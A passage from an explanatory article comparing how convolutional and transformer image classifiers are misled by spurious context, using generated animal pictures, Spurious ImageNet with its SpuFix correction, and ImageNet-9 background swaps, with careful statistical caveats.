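We can't tell from the pairs which part of the recipe matters, because many settings change together, including training length and augmentation. CutMix is an obvious candidate because it puts training objects in unusual surroundings. But it could also strengthen the association that causes the error. If the rectangle pasted from another photograph contains the firefighters but not the truck, the picture still gets a partial "fire truck" label. Retraining one network without CutMix would be an easy way to measure its effect.

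### Width, depth and attention

With firefighters, extra depth improves on the ordinary ResNet-50 about as much as extra width does. The ResNet-50 has an accuracy of 30.1%, and the wide residual network in the selected rows gets 60.6%. The older ResNet-101, which has more layers of ordinary width, gets 60.4% with fewer parameters than the wide network.

Most of the advantage disappears with the newer recipe, where widening the 50-layer network adds 3.8 points and widening the 101-layer network subtracts 2.4. With shrimp, the wide version does worse than the ordinary one in three of the four comparisons. So the table isn't good evidence that width itself protects against misleading context. The old recipe may have left a plain ResNet-50 with a lot of room for improvement, and more width, more depth or better training could each provide much of that improvement.

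Size in general does seem to help with firefighters. The seven RegNetY networks trained with the newer recipe range from 4 million to 145 million parameters and score, from smallest to largest, 72.1, 81.7, 88.2, 94.6, 98.2, 98.7 and 98.0%. With shrimp, the same seven score 87.9, 88.0, 74.1, 75.4, 67.5, 83.5 and 79.6%, so the improvement with size did not carry over.

Comparing Swin with ConvNeXt is the best available way to isolate the effect of attention, because the two have similar layouts and nearly equal parameter counts, but only Swin uses attention. ConvNeXt is also 0.4 to 1 point more accurate on ImageNet.

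| Size | Firefighters: Swin | Firefighters: ConvNeXt | Shrimp: Swin | Shrimp: ConvNeXt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 72.7 | 77.2 | 81.6 | 69.8 |
| Small | 74.3 | 92.9 | 81.4 | 78.3 |
| Base | 81.5 | 83.5 | 72.6 | 78.0 |

ConvNeXt is ahead of Swin at all three sizes with firefighters, and Swin is ahead at two of three with shrimp. I wouldn't read much into either result, because the table also shows ConvNeXt-Small beating ConvNeXt-Base by 9.4 points with firefighters, and I wouldn't expect a smaller version of the same network to be that much more robust.

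Jumps of that size between neighbours suggest that two training runs of the same network could differ by several points, and the table has only one run per weight set.

Networks with nearly the same ImageNet accuracy can also differ widely on these pictures. ViT-L/16 trained from scratch and the newer RegNetX-1.6GF both get 79.7% on ImageNet, within 0.01 points of each other. On the pictures with firefighters, the transformer gets 55.9% and the RegNet, which has 9 million parameters, gets 82.2%. The older RegNetX-8GF is 0.3 points less accurate on ImageNet than those two and gets 41.8% on the pictures with firefighters.

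The results for ViT-B/16 are more favorable to transformers. It is one of seven weight sets with an ImageNet accuracy between 80.8% and 81.5%. Among these, it comes second on the firefighter pictures at 85.4%, in a range from 72.7% to 88.2%, and second to last on the shrimp pictures. It looks like an ordinary network of its accuracy, and attention seems neither to protect it nor to make it especially vulnerable.

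Among models trained only on ImageNet-1k, convolutional networks score highest in both scenarios. The newer RegNetY-16GF reaches 98.7% with firefighters, and EfficientNet-B6 reaches 95.6% with shrimp. The best transformers without convolutional blocks reach 85.7% and 86.0%. There are 90 convolutional weight sets and only ten such transformers, so the convolutional networks had many more chances to produce a high score. Still, their scores show that a network doesn't need attention to do well here.

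### Instagram pre-training

Torchvision uses the label "SWAG" for weights pre-trained on Instagram images, the name Singh and colleagues gave their hashtag-trained models. These weights are available for three RegNetY networks and three ViTs, each in a linear-probe version and a fully fine-tuned one. Torchvision offers ViT-H/14 only with this pre-training.

| Architecture | Firefighters, probe → fine-tuned | Dog alone | Dog with shrimp |
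|---|---|---|---|
| RegNetY-16GF | 78.3 → 99.6 | 100.0 → 97.7 | 90.7 → 78.2 |
| RegNetY-32GF | 97.2 → 99.6 | 100.0 → 93.5 | 85.6 → 71.5 |
| RegNetY-128GF | 90.8 → 99.6 | 99.9 → 54.4 | 96.9 → 67.8 |
| ViT-B/16 | 79.2 → 88.9 | 99.9 → 95.8 | 84.6 → 59.1 |
| ViT-L/16 | 97.4 → 92.1 | 100.0 → 100.0 | 72.5 → 93.3 |
| ViT-H/14 | 99.7 → 99.4 | 100.0 → 98.5 | 96.1 → 86.4 |

With firefighters, four of the six networks do better after full fine-tuning, ViT-H/14 barely changes, and ViT-L/16 does worse. One might expect more of them to do worse, since full fine-tuning lets ImageNet's pairing of firefighters and fire trucks affect the whole network. With shrimp, five of the six do worse, by 10 to 29 points, and ViT-L/16 does better.

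These pairs also differ in image size. The linear probes take images of 224 pixels a side, while PyTorch lists 384 pixels for the fine-tuned ViT-B/16, 512 for ViT-L/16 and 518 for ViT-H/14. For RegNetY-16GF, PyTorch lists 15.9 billion operations per image for the probe and 46.7 billion for the fine-tuned version, the increase expected from going to 384 pixels. Larger images could make both a bird's crest and a plate of shrimp easier to recognise, so the comparison can't separate the effect of fine-tuning from that of resolution.

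Comparing the linear probes with the networks trained from scratch shows the effect of pre-training more clearly, because both take 224-pixel images. This comparison is possible for four architectures. For the RegNets, the from-scratch figures below come from the newer recipe.

| Architecture | Firefighters, scratch → probe | Shrimp, scratch → probe |
|---|---|---|
| RegNetY-16GF | 98.7 → 78.3 | 83.5 → 90.7 |
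| RegNetY-32GF | 98.0 → 97.2 | 79.6 → 85.6 |
| ViT-B/16 | 85.4 → 79.2 | 75.2 → 84.6 |
| ViT-L/16 | 55.9 → 97.4 | 76.0 → 72.5 |

ViT-L/16 gains 41.5 points with firefighters from pre-training on billions of images. None of the other three networks gains, and RegNetY-16GF loses 20 points. The simplest reading is that pre-training helped a network that had learned poorly from ImageNet-1k alone and did little for networks that had learned well. With shrimp, the other three gain 6 to 9 points and ViT-L/16 loses 3.5.

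Preprocessing may slightly bias even this comparison. The preprocessing that PyTorch supplies with the ViT-L/16 trained from scratch resizes the picture to 242 pixels and keeps only the central 224, which removes about 14% of a square picture's area. The preprocessing for the Instagram versions keeps the whole square. If the team used these settings, the Instagram versions were shown more of a firefighter at the edge of the frame than the version trained from scratch. The effect is probably minor, since the animals are mostly near the centre, but it would be easy to remove.

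The linear probe on ViT-L/16 gets 97.4%, while the CLIP probe got 5.3% with firefighters. Both are linear classifiers trained on ImageNet-1k, on top of a frozen 24-layer vision transformer with web-scale pre-training. Some of the gap must come from CLIP's role in choosing the cue. Some may come from the pre-training, since CLIP learned from captions and the other model from hashtags. Results for large pretrained vision transformers on these pictures therefore cover nearly the full possible range.

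### When the dog and the peafowl disagree

The newer recipe raised RegNetY-3.2GF's score from 33.5% to 94.6% with firefighters but lowered it from 90.9% to 75.4% with shrimp. RegNetX-8GF and RegNetY-32GF also improved with firefighters and got worse with shrimp, but by smaller amounts. In the other 21 pairs, the newer recipe improved scores with both, and the average gain over all 24 was 20.2 points.

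Much of that gain is unrelated to the shrimp. The newer recipe also improves accuracy on the dog alone, by 11.2 points on average, so the average drop shrinks by only 9 points. In ten of the 24 pairs the drop gets larger. For example, RegNetY-8GF's accuracy with shrimp rises from 54.8% to 67.5%, but its accuracy on the dog alone rises from 71.3% to 96.8%, so the drop grows from 16.5 to 29.3 points. Whether the newer recipe made this network more robust depends on whether robustness means accuracy with shrimp or the size of the drop. Someone who wants correct labels should prefer the newer weights, even though adding shrimp lowers their accuracy by more.

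A network can be accurate on ImageNet and still often fail to recognise the dog alone. The fine-tuned RegNetY-128GF has the second-highest ImageNet accuracy of all 113 weight sets, 88.2%, but recognises only 54.4% of the plain dog pictures. AlexNet, the oldest and least accurate network on the list, recognises 96.2%. Adding shrimp and pasta raises the RegNet's accuracy to 67.8%, a drop of −13.4 points, but this is not evidence that shrimp help to identify a dog.

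A likelier explanation is that the RegNet confuses breeds. ImageNet-1k has separate classes for the Greater Swiss mountain dog, the Appenzeller and the EntleBucher, which all have similar black, white and rust-coloured coats. The Bernese mountain dogs that FLUX generates may be close to the boundary with one of these classes, so a network with a slightly different boundary would misclassify many pictures at once. The second prompt produces somewhat different dogs, in different poses, which may fall on the other side. The older RegNetX-3.2GF shows the same pattern, with 62.1% on the dog alone and 69.4% with shrimp. This kind of error rarely affects the peafowl, because no other ImageNet class closely resembles it.

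This makes it harder to compare, for example, the older ResNet-50 with the ViT-L/16 trained from scratch. With shrimp, their accuracy drops by almost the same amount, 19.4 and 19.3 points. But the ResNet starts from 73.9% and the transformer from 95.3%, so the ResNet loses 26% of its correct answers and the transformer loses 20%. After the drop, the transformer is 21.5 points ahead.

Over all 113 weight sets, the accuracies with firefighters and with shrimp have a correlation of about 0.7, but much of this comes from weak networks that do badly at everything. Among the 55 sets with at least 80% accuracy on ImageNet, which are the ones people would choose today, the correlation is only about 0.4. Two networks from the same family, about a point apart on ImageNet, can differ widely on these pictures. The older RegNetY-16GF gets 86.7% with firefighters and 49.8% with shrimp, while the older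 RegNetX-8GF gets 41.8% and 89.0%.

It seems plausible that each network learns its own mixture of strong and weak associations, which a given test picture may or may not trigger. Results like these would be hard to explain if resistance to misleading context were a single trait that a network has more or less of. Better training may weaken most of the associations without weakening the one that a particular test uses.

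### What 1,000 pictures can and cannot settle

The team generated enough pictures to measure each accuracy quite precisely. If a network gets a proportion *p* of *n* independent pictures right, the standard error is

√(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

For ViT-L/16 with firefighters, *p* is 0.559 and *n* is 1,000, so the standard error is 1.6 points and the 95% margin is about 3.1 points either way. The margin is smaller near 100%, about 0.8 points for EfficientNetV2-S at 98.3%. The older Wide ResNet-50-2 leads ViT-L/16 by 4.7 points. The standard error of that lead is about 2.2 points if the two networks' errors are unrelated, and smaller if they tend to fail on the same pictures, so the lead is probably real for pictures from this prompt and generator.

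The number of scenarios matters more than the number of pictures when comparing how the networks handle misleading context in general. The table has two scenarios. The wide network leads by 4.7 points in one, and ViT-L/16 leads by 12.1 in the other. Averaged over the two scenarios, the transformer leads by 3.7 points.

If we treat the two scenarios as a random sample of the combinations of animal and cue the team could have tried, the standard error of the average is 8.4 points, half the difference between the two results. With two observations, the usual 95% interval extends 12.7 standard errors in each direction, or about 107 points. Accuracies can't differ by more than 100 points, so the interval excludes nothing. Generating a million pictures per prompt would barely change it, but adding twenty scenarios with 100 pictures each would make it much narrower.

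The same calculation is just as inconclusive for the newer recipe, whose average gains of 35.4 and 20.2 points in the two scenarios give a mean of 27.8 with an interval of roughly ±96. The case for the recipe is stronger than this interval suggests, because it improved accuracy in both scenarios for most architectures and there are independent reasons to expect better training to help. But two scenarios are too few to estimate reliably how much it would help in a third.

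For the CLIP probe, the team counted how often the wrong answer was the induced class, but for the torchvision networks they report only accuracy. AlexNet's 95.4% error rate with firefighters might come mostly from "fire truck" answers, or it might include many answers like "crash helmet" or "gas mask", which are also ImageNet classes and could describe what the firefighters are wearing. Without the plumber pictures, we also can't subtract the errors that come from a busier picture alone. The same is true of every other row and of the shrimp pictures. The team could have saved each network's top label with no extra work, and anyone who reruns the pictures could recover the counts.

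Until someone does, the table is more useful for refuting general claims than for ranking networks, because one clear exception refutes a claim that some property always protects, whereas a ranking needs many scenarios. Size and attention don't guarantee protection, since ViT-L/16 trained from scratch loses 44.1 points with firefighters. Adding Instagram pre-training doesn't guarantee it either, since the fine-tuned ViT-B/16 loses 36.7 points with shrimp. The newer RegNetY-16GF has neither attention nor extra data and loses 1.3 points with firefighters, so neither is necessary for a good result there. The linear probe on ViT-H/14, a large pretrained transformer, nearly avoids both of these errors, losing 0.3 points with firefighters and 3.9 with shrimp. The linear probe on the convolutional RegNetY-128GF does slightly better with shrimp, losing 3.0.

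## Photographs that show the context without the object

The peafowl and dog tests covered two pairings of animal and context. Spurious ImageNet, a dataset by Neuhaus and colleagues, covers 100 classes with 7,500 real photographs, none of which shows the object its class is named after. The "hummingbird" photographs show feeders or red flowers, and the "freight car" photographs show graffiti. If a classifier labels a photograph of a feeder "hummingbird", the feeder alone was enough to produce that label. The photograph contains no bird that the classifier could have missed, so the lack of a control like the plumbers matters less here.

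### Splitting a class score into parts

The search for cues started from a ResNet-50 trained to be *adversarially robust*, meaning that its answer should stay the same when someone slightly alters the pixels to cause an error. Its last layer computes a score for "hummingbird" by multiplying each of 2,048 features by a weight and adding up the products.

Neuhaus and colleagues computed the list of products for every hummingbird photograph in the training set and applied *principal component analysis*, which finds the directions in which the lists vary most between photographs. One of these directions separated photographs that include a feeder from those that don't. The team checked the photographs and found a feeder in 15% of them and part of one in another 15%.

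Each direction, or *component*, adds a definite amount to the class score:

contribution = (sum of the entries of *v*) × (*v* · *d*)

Here *v* is the component, a vector of length 1, and *d* is the photograph's list of products minus the average list for the class. For example, if there were only two features and a photograph exceeded the class average by 2 on one product and 1 on the other, its score would be 3 above average. The component (0.6, 0.8) would contribute 1.4 × 2.0 = 2.8 and the component (0.8, −0.6) would contribute 0.2 × 1.0 = 0.2, which together make up the 3 points. If (0.6, 0.8) were the feeder component, we could say the feeder added 2.8 points to this photograph's hummingbird score.

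To see what a component responds to, the team started with a plain grey image and changed its pixels to maximise the component's contribution. They used a robust network because this process produces recognisable shapes in one, but something like noise in an ordinary network. For each class, they did this for the 128 components with the most variation and kept the ten whose images the network most confidently assigned to the class.

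A machine learning researcher then reviewed all 1,000 classes. For each component, the researcher saw the generated image, the five training photographs with the largest contributions, and heat maps showing where in each picture the contribution came from. A component counted as spurious if the generated image mainly showed something other than the object, all five photographs contained that thing, and the heat maps lay mostly off the object. The review took about 45 seconds per class, or 13 hours overall, and found 337 spurious components. A second person rejected 15, leaving 322 across 233 classes.

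### Seventy-five photographs for each cue

For the dataset, the team chose 100 of the cues, each from a different class. They took most of the photographs from OpenImages, a public collection of 9 million, and searched Flickr where OpenImages had too few, as with hummingbird feeders.

A photograph was eligible only if at least two of four networks gave it the label of the absent object. The networks were the robust ResNet-50, a ResNeXt-101 (a ResNet variant with parallel groups of filters), an EfficientNet-B5 and a ConvNeXt-B. The team sorted the eligible photographs by the cue's contribution in the robust network and reviewed them from the highest contribution down. They kept a photograph only if two people agreed that it showed the cue and not the object, and stopped at 75 per class.

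### Scoring a picture that has no right answer

Accuracy doesn't work well as a measure on these photographs. ImageNet-1k has no class for bird feeders, so a classifier can't label a picture of one correctly. Spurious ImageNet instead compares the probability a classifier assigns to "hummingbird" on the feeder photographs with the probability it assigns on ImageNet validation photographs of hummingbirds.

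The score is the AUC, short for "area under the curve". If every true photograph is paired with every cue-only photograph, the AUC is the share of pairs in which the true one gets the higher probability. For example, if four hummingbird photographs get probabilities of 0.95, 0.80, 0.60 and 0.30, and three feeder photographs get 0.70, 0.40 and 0.20, there are 12 pairs. The hummingbird photographs at 0.95 and 0.80 each rank above all three feeder photographs, the one at 0.60 ranks above two, and the one at 0.30 ranks above one. The hummingbird photograph therefore ranks higher in 9 of the 12 pairs, and the AUC is 0.75.

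An AUC of 1 means that every photograph of the object outranks every cue-only one, and random guessing would give 0.5. The robust ResNet-50 gets 0.279 for "flagpole", so it usually assigns that label more confidence for a flag without a pole than for a real flagpole. Each class has 50 validation photographs and 75 cue-only ones, which gives 3,750 pairs to compare. A model's overall score is its average AUC over the 100 classes.

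The AUC depends only on the order of the probabilities. If a classifier gave every hummingbird photograph a "hummingbird" probability of 0.95 and every feeder photograph 0.90, its AUC would be a perfect 1, yet it would label every feeder "hummingbird". A ConvNeXt-L with ImageNet-21k pre-training comes close to this on the class "quill", whose cue is handwriting. Its AUC is 0.93, but it labels more than 70% of the handwriting photographs "quill".

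A low AUC can also have more than one cause. The same ConvNeXt-L scores 0.69 on "puck" and gives that label to all 75 photographs of ice hockey without a visible puck. But in the validation photographs the puck is often tiny or out of the frame, so the test mostly compares photographs of players with other photographs of players. Neuhaus and colleagues conclude that the network never learned what a puck is. Even a classifier that relied little on context in other classes couldn't be expected to score near 1 on such a class.

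### Pre-training shrinks the gap between designs

The comparison that Neuhaus and colleagues presented at a computer vision conference in 2023 includes ten architectures in two versions, one trained on ImageNet-1k alone and the other pre-trained on ImageNet-21k and then fine-tuned on ImageNet-1k. DeiT3 is a later version of the DeiT recipe for plain vision transformers, and ConvNeXtV2 is a revised ConvNeXt that is also trained to fill in hidden parts of images.

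| Architecture | Design | ImageNet-1k only | ImageNet-21k, then fine-tuned | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNetV2-M | convolutional | 0.846 | 0.892 | +0.046 |
| EfficientNetV2-L | convolutional | 0.851 | 0.893 | +0.042 |
| ConvNeXt-B | convolutional | 0.802 | 0.892 | +0.090 |
| ConvNeXt-L | convolutional | 0.803 | 0.910 | +0.107 |
| ConvNeXtV2-B | convolutional | 0.848 | 0.907 | +0.059 |
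| ConvNeXtV2-L | convolutional | 0.845 | 0.905 | +0.060 |
| ConvNeXtV2-H | convolutional | 0.867 | 0.919 | +0.052 |
| DeiT3-S | transformer | 0.851 | 0.845 | −0.006 |
| DeiT3-L | transformer | 0.863 | 0.895 | +0.032 |
| ViT-B | transformer | 0.850 | 0.917 | +0.067 |

Nine of the ten improve, and the average gain is 0.055. Without pre-training, ViT-B leads ConvNeXt-L by 0.047. Pre-training makes both much better and narrows the lead to 0.007. The pre-trained ViT-B leads the ConvNeXt-L trained from scratch by 0.114, but ConvNeXt-L can close nearly all of that gap with the same pre-training.

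The wider comparison shows the same pattern. Among weight sets trained only on ImageNet-1k, the 18 convolutional ones average 0.822 and the five transformers average 0.862, leaving out two adversarially robust networks. Among those pre-trained on ImageNet-21k and fine-tuned, ten convolutional ones average 0.901 and twelve transformers average 0.896. The transformers BEiT-L and its successor BEiTV2-L score highest in this group at 0.921, followed by ConvNeXtV2-H at 0.919. That difference is within sampling error, which is roughly 0.003 for a mean score near 0.92 with this many photographs.

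The best model trained only on ImageNet-1k is VOLO-D5, a transformer that scores 0.882 with images 512 pixels a side. At 224 pixels it scores 0.863, slightly below the convolutional ConvNeXtV2-H. A ViT-B pre-trained on ImageNet-21k also scores higher with larger images, rising from 0.881 at 224 pixels to 0.905 at 384. Some differences that seem to come from the design may therefore be due to image size.

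The training recipe probably matters too. An ordinary ResNet-50 scores 0.851, level with ViT-B and DeiT3-S, and all three have an ImageNet accuracy of about 81%. The deeper ResNet-101 is more accurate, at 82.8%, but scores only 0.748. Extra layers of the same kind seem unlikely to lower the score that much. The two ResNets come from a library that collects weights trained in different ways, so a difference in recipe is a more likely explanation.

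### Why a label for bird feeders helps

Neuhaus and colleagues attribute the gain from ImageNet-21k to its labels. The larger dataset has classes for flags, bird feeders and eucalyptus, which are the misleading contexts for "flagpole", "hummingbird" and "koala". A network trained on ImageNet-21k is penalized for labeling a lone feeder a hummingbird, so it has to develop features that distinguish the two. Fine-tuning then starts from those features.

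If this is right, a network that still has all the ImageNet-21k labels should do better than its fine-tuned version, and most do. ConvNeXt-L falls from 0.943 to 0.910 with fine-tuning, and ViT-L from 0.931 to 0.914. Some of this drop may come from the change in labels rather than from forgetting. A network with a "flag" label can give it most of the probability, which leaves less for "flagpole". Fine-tuning removes the "flag" label.

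Swin is an exception. Its reported scores rise with fine-tuning, from 0.808 to 0.877 for Swin-B and from 0.820 to 0.898 for Swin-L, although the paper's text says they fall. So having the extra labels doesn't guarantee a good score. A more direct test of the explanation would be to sort the 100 classes by whether ImageNet-21k has a label for their context and check whether the labelled ones gain more. The paper plots scores for individual classes but doesn't make this comparison.

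The explanation also fits the finding that far larger image collections add little. A ViT-L/14 pre-trained with CLIP's method on LAION-2B, about two billion captioned web images, scores 0.912 after fine-tuning. The ViT-L/16 pre-trained on ImageNet-21k, which has less than a hundredth as many images, scores 0.914. ConvNeXt-L scores lower when pre-trained on the web images (0.879) than on ImageNet-21k (0.910). EVA-G, a much larger transformer trained partly by predicting hidden parts of images, scores 0.919.

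Web captions mention bird feeders, but they don't label pictures consistently. Someone who posts a photograph of an empty feeder may well write about the hummingbirds they are waiting for. More pictures of feeders help only if their captions distinguish the feeder from the bird. Classes like "puck" also limit how high any of these models can score, whatever data they were trained on.

Labels aren't the only way to get a high score, though. The best model with ImageNet-1k's 1,000 labels is an EfficientNet-B5, a convolutional network, at 0.924. It learned by *self-training*, in which one network labels a large set of photographs (here 300 million) and another learns from those labels. The same design trained on ImageNet-1k alone scores about 0.83. Two larger self-trained EfficientNets, B6 and B7, score 0.875 and 0.907, so the B5 result may be partly luck.

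Some classes remain difficult even after ImageNet-21k pre-training. "Bakery", "flagpole", "wing" and "pole" can have an AUC as low as 0.5 in the fine-tuned networks. "Bookshop", whose cue is a storefront, also remains strongly affected. ImageNet-21k has separate labels for flags and flagpoles, and a ViT-B with all the ImageNet-21k labels scores much higher on "flagpole" than the fine-tuned ViT-B, though still low. A flagpole is a thin line that nearly always appears with a large, colourful flag, so the flag is easier to learn. Similarly, a bookshop differs from neighbouring shops mainly in what is in its window.

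### Photographs chosen by convolutional networks

The four models used to select the photographs are all convolutional. The dataset includes only photographs that at least two of them misclassified, so their average error rate on it is at least 50% by construction. Transformers were not used in the selection, so the dataset could make them look better than they are.

The results show some sign of this. Of the 18 ordinary convolutional weight sets trained only on ImageNet-1k, 13 come from the same families as the selection models (ResNet, ResNeXt, EfficientNet and ConvNeXt). These 13 average 0.811, which is 0.051 below the transformers. The other five, from the newer EfficientNetV2 and ConvNeXtV2 families, average 0.851, which is 0.011 below the transformers. But these five are also about two points more accurate on ImageNet than the 13, so selection may not explain the whole difference.

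Two results suggest that a network won't necessarily score badly just because a related network was used to select the photographs. The ordinary ResNet-50 ties with ViT-B even though its robust version was used in the selection. A robust ResNet-50 from another research group, which wasn't used in the selection, scores 0.651, almost as low as the 0.630 of the one that was. So most of the robust network's low score seems to come from how such networks are trained, or from their low accuracy (57% on ImageNet).

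The selection should help transformers, so it can't explain why they only tie with convolutional networks after pre-training. That tie is therefore fairly strong evidence against a large benefit from attention.

The size of the pre-training gain is less certain. The team looked for errors that networks learn from ImageNet-1k, not for new ones that a network might learn from ImageNet-21k or the web. *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features* raises this objection for CLIP models, which may learn associations from web images that ImageNet-based tests don't cover. ConvNeXt-B and ConvNeXt-L, the models in the table most closely related to a selection model, gain the most from pre-training, perhaps partly because the photographs put their original versions at a disadvantage. But ViT-B isn't closely related to any selection model and still gains 0.067, so the selection probably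 didn't produce the whole effect.

### Subtracting the feeder from the score

Each cue adds a known amount to the class score, so SpuFix can correct the score by subtracting a spurious component's contribution whenever it is positive. In the two-feature example, it would remove the feeder's 2.8 points and leave the other 0.2 unchanged. It needs no retraining or new labels.

Other networks have different features, so SpuFix has to find the feeder in them first. It looks at the training photographs of the class and picks the direction in the new network's weighted features that rises and falls most closely with the feeder's contribution in the robust ResNet-50. This works for transformers as well, but the gains are mostly small:

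| Model | Training data before any fine-tuning | Original | With SpuFix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust ResNet-50 | ImageNet-1k | 0.630 | 0.763 |
| ViT-B | ImageNet-1k | 0.850 | 0.859 |
| VOLO-D5 | ImageNet-1k | 0.882 | 0.907 |
| ViT-B | ImageNet-21k | 0.917 | 0.925 |
| BEiT-L | ImageNet-21k | 0.921 | 0.927 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | LAION-2B | 0.912 | 0.914 |

The transformers in the table lose at most 0.1 points of ImageNet accuracy. For a ViT-B trained on ImageNet-1k, the correction helps much less overall than ImageNet-21k pre-training, but more on a few bad classes, including "flagpole" and "bookshop".

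This test is circular because the team chose the photographs using the same contributions that SpuFix removes. They therefore gathered ten more pictures each of feeders, canal-side buildings and US flags without using a network to select them. The robust ResNet-50 classified 21 of these 30 pictures as the absent hummingbird, gondola or flagpole, and SpuFix reduced that to 7. Running a ViT and a ConvNeXt on a few hundred pictures gathered this way would also be a good way to check the comparison between designs.

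### Work since 2025

Recent papers have used the dataset to test corrections and detectors, but have not repeated the broad comparison of classifiers. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) uses a *sparse autoencoder* to look for the source of the error inside a vision transformer. This second network breaks the transformer's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. For "freight car", three features in one layer, for wheels, containers and graffiti, contribute to the final answer.

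Switching off the graffiti feature, and one such feature in each of six other classes, raised the mean AUC over the seven classes from 0.854 to 0.904 and lowered accuracy by only 0.1 points. SpuFix reached 0.917 on the same classes, but it uses each class's whole training set, whereas a single photograph per class was enough to find these features. Attention in this transformer had therefore left the graffiti as separate, removable evidence rather than fusing it with the train into one pattern.

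In *Spurious-Aware Prototype Refinement for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Zohrabi, Hasani and colleagues (2025) used the photographs for a different task, detecting pictures that belong to none of the 100 classes. Their method averages a frozen network's features over groups of training photographs from each class, and flags a new picture if it lies far from all of these averages. The AUC is 0.943 with ConvNeXt-B as the frozen network, 0.937 with Swin-B, 0.895 with DeiT-B, 0.861 with ViT-S and 0.853 with ResNet-50. These figures aren't comparable with the earlier ones, and the networks differ in size and training. Still, the highest score comes from a convolutional network, even though another ConvNeXt-B was used to help select the photographs for their difficulty.

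DINOv2-S, a small transformer trained on a large image collection without labels, scores 0.855 on this test, about the same as ResNet-50. This fits the idea that labels matter more than the number of images, but DINOv2-S is also much smaller than the best-performing networks.

Researchers now also test vision-language models. In *DASH* (2025), a language model describes scenes with only the context, such as a feeder in a garden, and these descriptions help find pictures in which a vision-language model reports an absent object. *SpurLens* (2025) uses different photographs of the 100 classes from Spurious ImageNet, and compares how often a model recognises an object with and without a suspected cue nearby. For the American alligator, the largest difference among 32 candidate cues was 4 points for Qwen2-VL, 17 for GPT-4o-mini and 25 for Llama 3.2, all models from 2024. Because each figure is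 the largest of 32, chance will have inflated it somewhat.

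## Objects pasted onto other backgrounds

The photographs in Spurious ImageNet show the context without the object. Researchers can also cut an object out of one photograph and paste it onto the background of another. These *composites* let them control exactly which object appears on which background, but they also introduce cut edges, mismatched light and unrealistic scenes, such as cars in the sky.

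Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues introduced the best-known collection, ImageNet-9, in *Noise or Signal* (2020). It merges some of ImageNet's classes into nine broad ones, such as dogs, birds and wheeled vehicles. In one set of composites, every object gets a background from another picture of its own broad class, so a dog might move from one lawn to another. In another set, the background comes from a class picked at random, and the dog might end up under water. The usual score is the difference between the two:

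background gap = accuracy on same-class backgrounds − accuracy on random-class backgrounds

Both sets contain composites, so the subtraction should cancel most of the harm caused by pasting itself. The peafowl test had no control like the same-class set.

### A lead for the transformer, but a wider gap

Paul and Chen (2021), in *Vision Transformers are Robust Learners*, tested a ViT-L/16 and two convolutional networks on ImageNet-9. One convolutional network was a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet-1k. The other, from the Big Transfer (BiT) family of enlarged ResNets, had 101 layers and three times the usual number of channels. The transformer and the BiT network were both pre-trained on ImageNet-21k and then fine-tuned on ImageNet-1k. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

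| Network | Pre-training | Original pictures | Same-class background | Random-class background | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | none | 95.6 | 86.2 | 78.9 | 7.3 |
| BiT R101x3 | ImageNet-21k | 94.3 | 81.2 | 76.6 | 4.6 |
| ViT-L/16 | ImageNet-21k | 96.7 | 88.5 | 81.7 | 6.8 |

Paul and Chen concluded that the transformer was more robust to background changes than BiT. The transformer has the highest accuracy on all three sets of pictures, but its accuracy gap is 2.2 points wider than BiT's. It also loses a larger share of its correct answers when the background's class changes, 7.7% compared with BiT's 5.6%.

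The transformer leads BiT by 2.4 points on the original pictures, 7.3 on same-class backgrounds and 5.1 on random-class ones. BiT therefore seems to do badly on composites in general, perhaps because of the cut edges, while the transformer loses more accuracy when the background changes from the same class to a random one. That loss is more relevant to spurious context than the transformer's overall lead, and it is 2.2 points smaller for BiT, the convolutional network.

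The ResNet-50 has about a fifteenth of BiT's parameters and no extra training data, yet it beats BiT on all three sets. ImageNet-9 also includes a harder challenge, which searches for the background that most impairs a given model's performance on each picture. The ResNet-50 scores 22.3% on this challenge, the transformer 20.0% and BiT 3.8%. Paul and Chen suspected that the transformer lost local detail by cutting pictures into patches, but that wouldn't explain BiT's result, since BiT doesn't use patches.

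Part of the explanation may be how Paul and Chen prepared the images. Pinto and colleagues found that BiT networks are unusually sensitive to image preparation. BiT R101x3 gets 78.2% on ImageNet with the standard steps (shrink the picture to 256 pixels, keep the central 224) and 84.2% with the settings recommended for that network, while ViT-L/16 hardly changes. Pinto and colleagues used the standard steps on ImageNet-9, and their results for BiT R101x3 agree with Paul and Chen's to the second decimal on two of the three sets. Paul and Chen therefore probably used the standard steps too, and compared their transformer with a convolutional network performing well below its best.

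### Newer convolutional networks on the same swaps

Pinto and colleagues object more broadly that the differences such comparisons attribute to attention could come from other parts of the design or from the training. Earlier comparisons also left out the newest convolutional networks. Pinto and colleagues included ConvNeXt and pre-trained every network on ImageNet-21k. The table shows some of their 13 models, with ImageNet accuracy measured under the standard image preparation.

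| Network | Parameters (millions) | ImageNet-1k | Same-class background | Random-class background | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiT R50x3 | 217 | 77.9 | 85.1 | 80.2 | 4.9 |
| BiT R152x4 | 936 | 78.2 | 81.2 | 75.3 | 5.8 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 88 | 85.5 | 94.0 | 90.4 | 3.5 |
| ConvNeXt-XL | 348 | 86.6 | 95.2 | 92.3 | 2.9 |
| ViT-B/16 | 86 | 78.0 | 92.4 | 88.0 | 4.3 |
| ViT-L/16 | 304 | 84.4 | 94.1 | 90.1 | 4.0 |
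| Swin-B | 87 | 84.7 | 90.9 | 86.5 | 4.5 |
| Swin-L | 195 | 85.8 | 93.0 | 88.5 | 4.5 |

ConvNeXt has the smallest gaps and the highest accuracy on random-class backgrounds, even though it has no attention. Among the three networks with 86 to 88 million parameters, ConvNeXt-B leads ViT-B/16 by 2.4 points on these backgrounds and Swin-B by 3.9. It also beats BiT R152x4, a convolutional network with more than ten times as many parameters, by 15 points. Pinto and colleagues cite contrasts like this one to argue against matching models by size, which Paul and Chen had done.

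The ViT-L/16 in this table gets 90.1% on random-class backgrounds, while Paul and Chen's got 81.7%. Both have the same architecture and ImageNet-21k pre-training, so the 8.4-point difference must come from something else, such as a different training recipe. This gap is larger than the 5.1 points by which Paul and Chen's transformer beat BiT.

General accuracy doesn't fully explain the differences between these networks either. ViT-B/16 is almost 7 points less accurate than Swin-B on ImageNet, but it is slightly more accurate on random-class backgrounds and has a slightly smaller gap.

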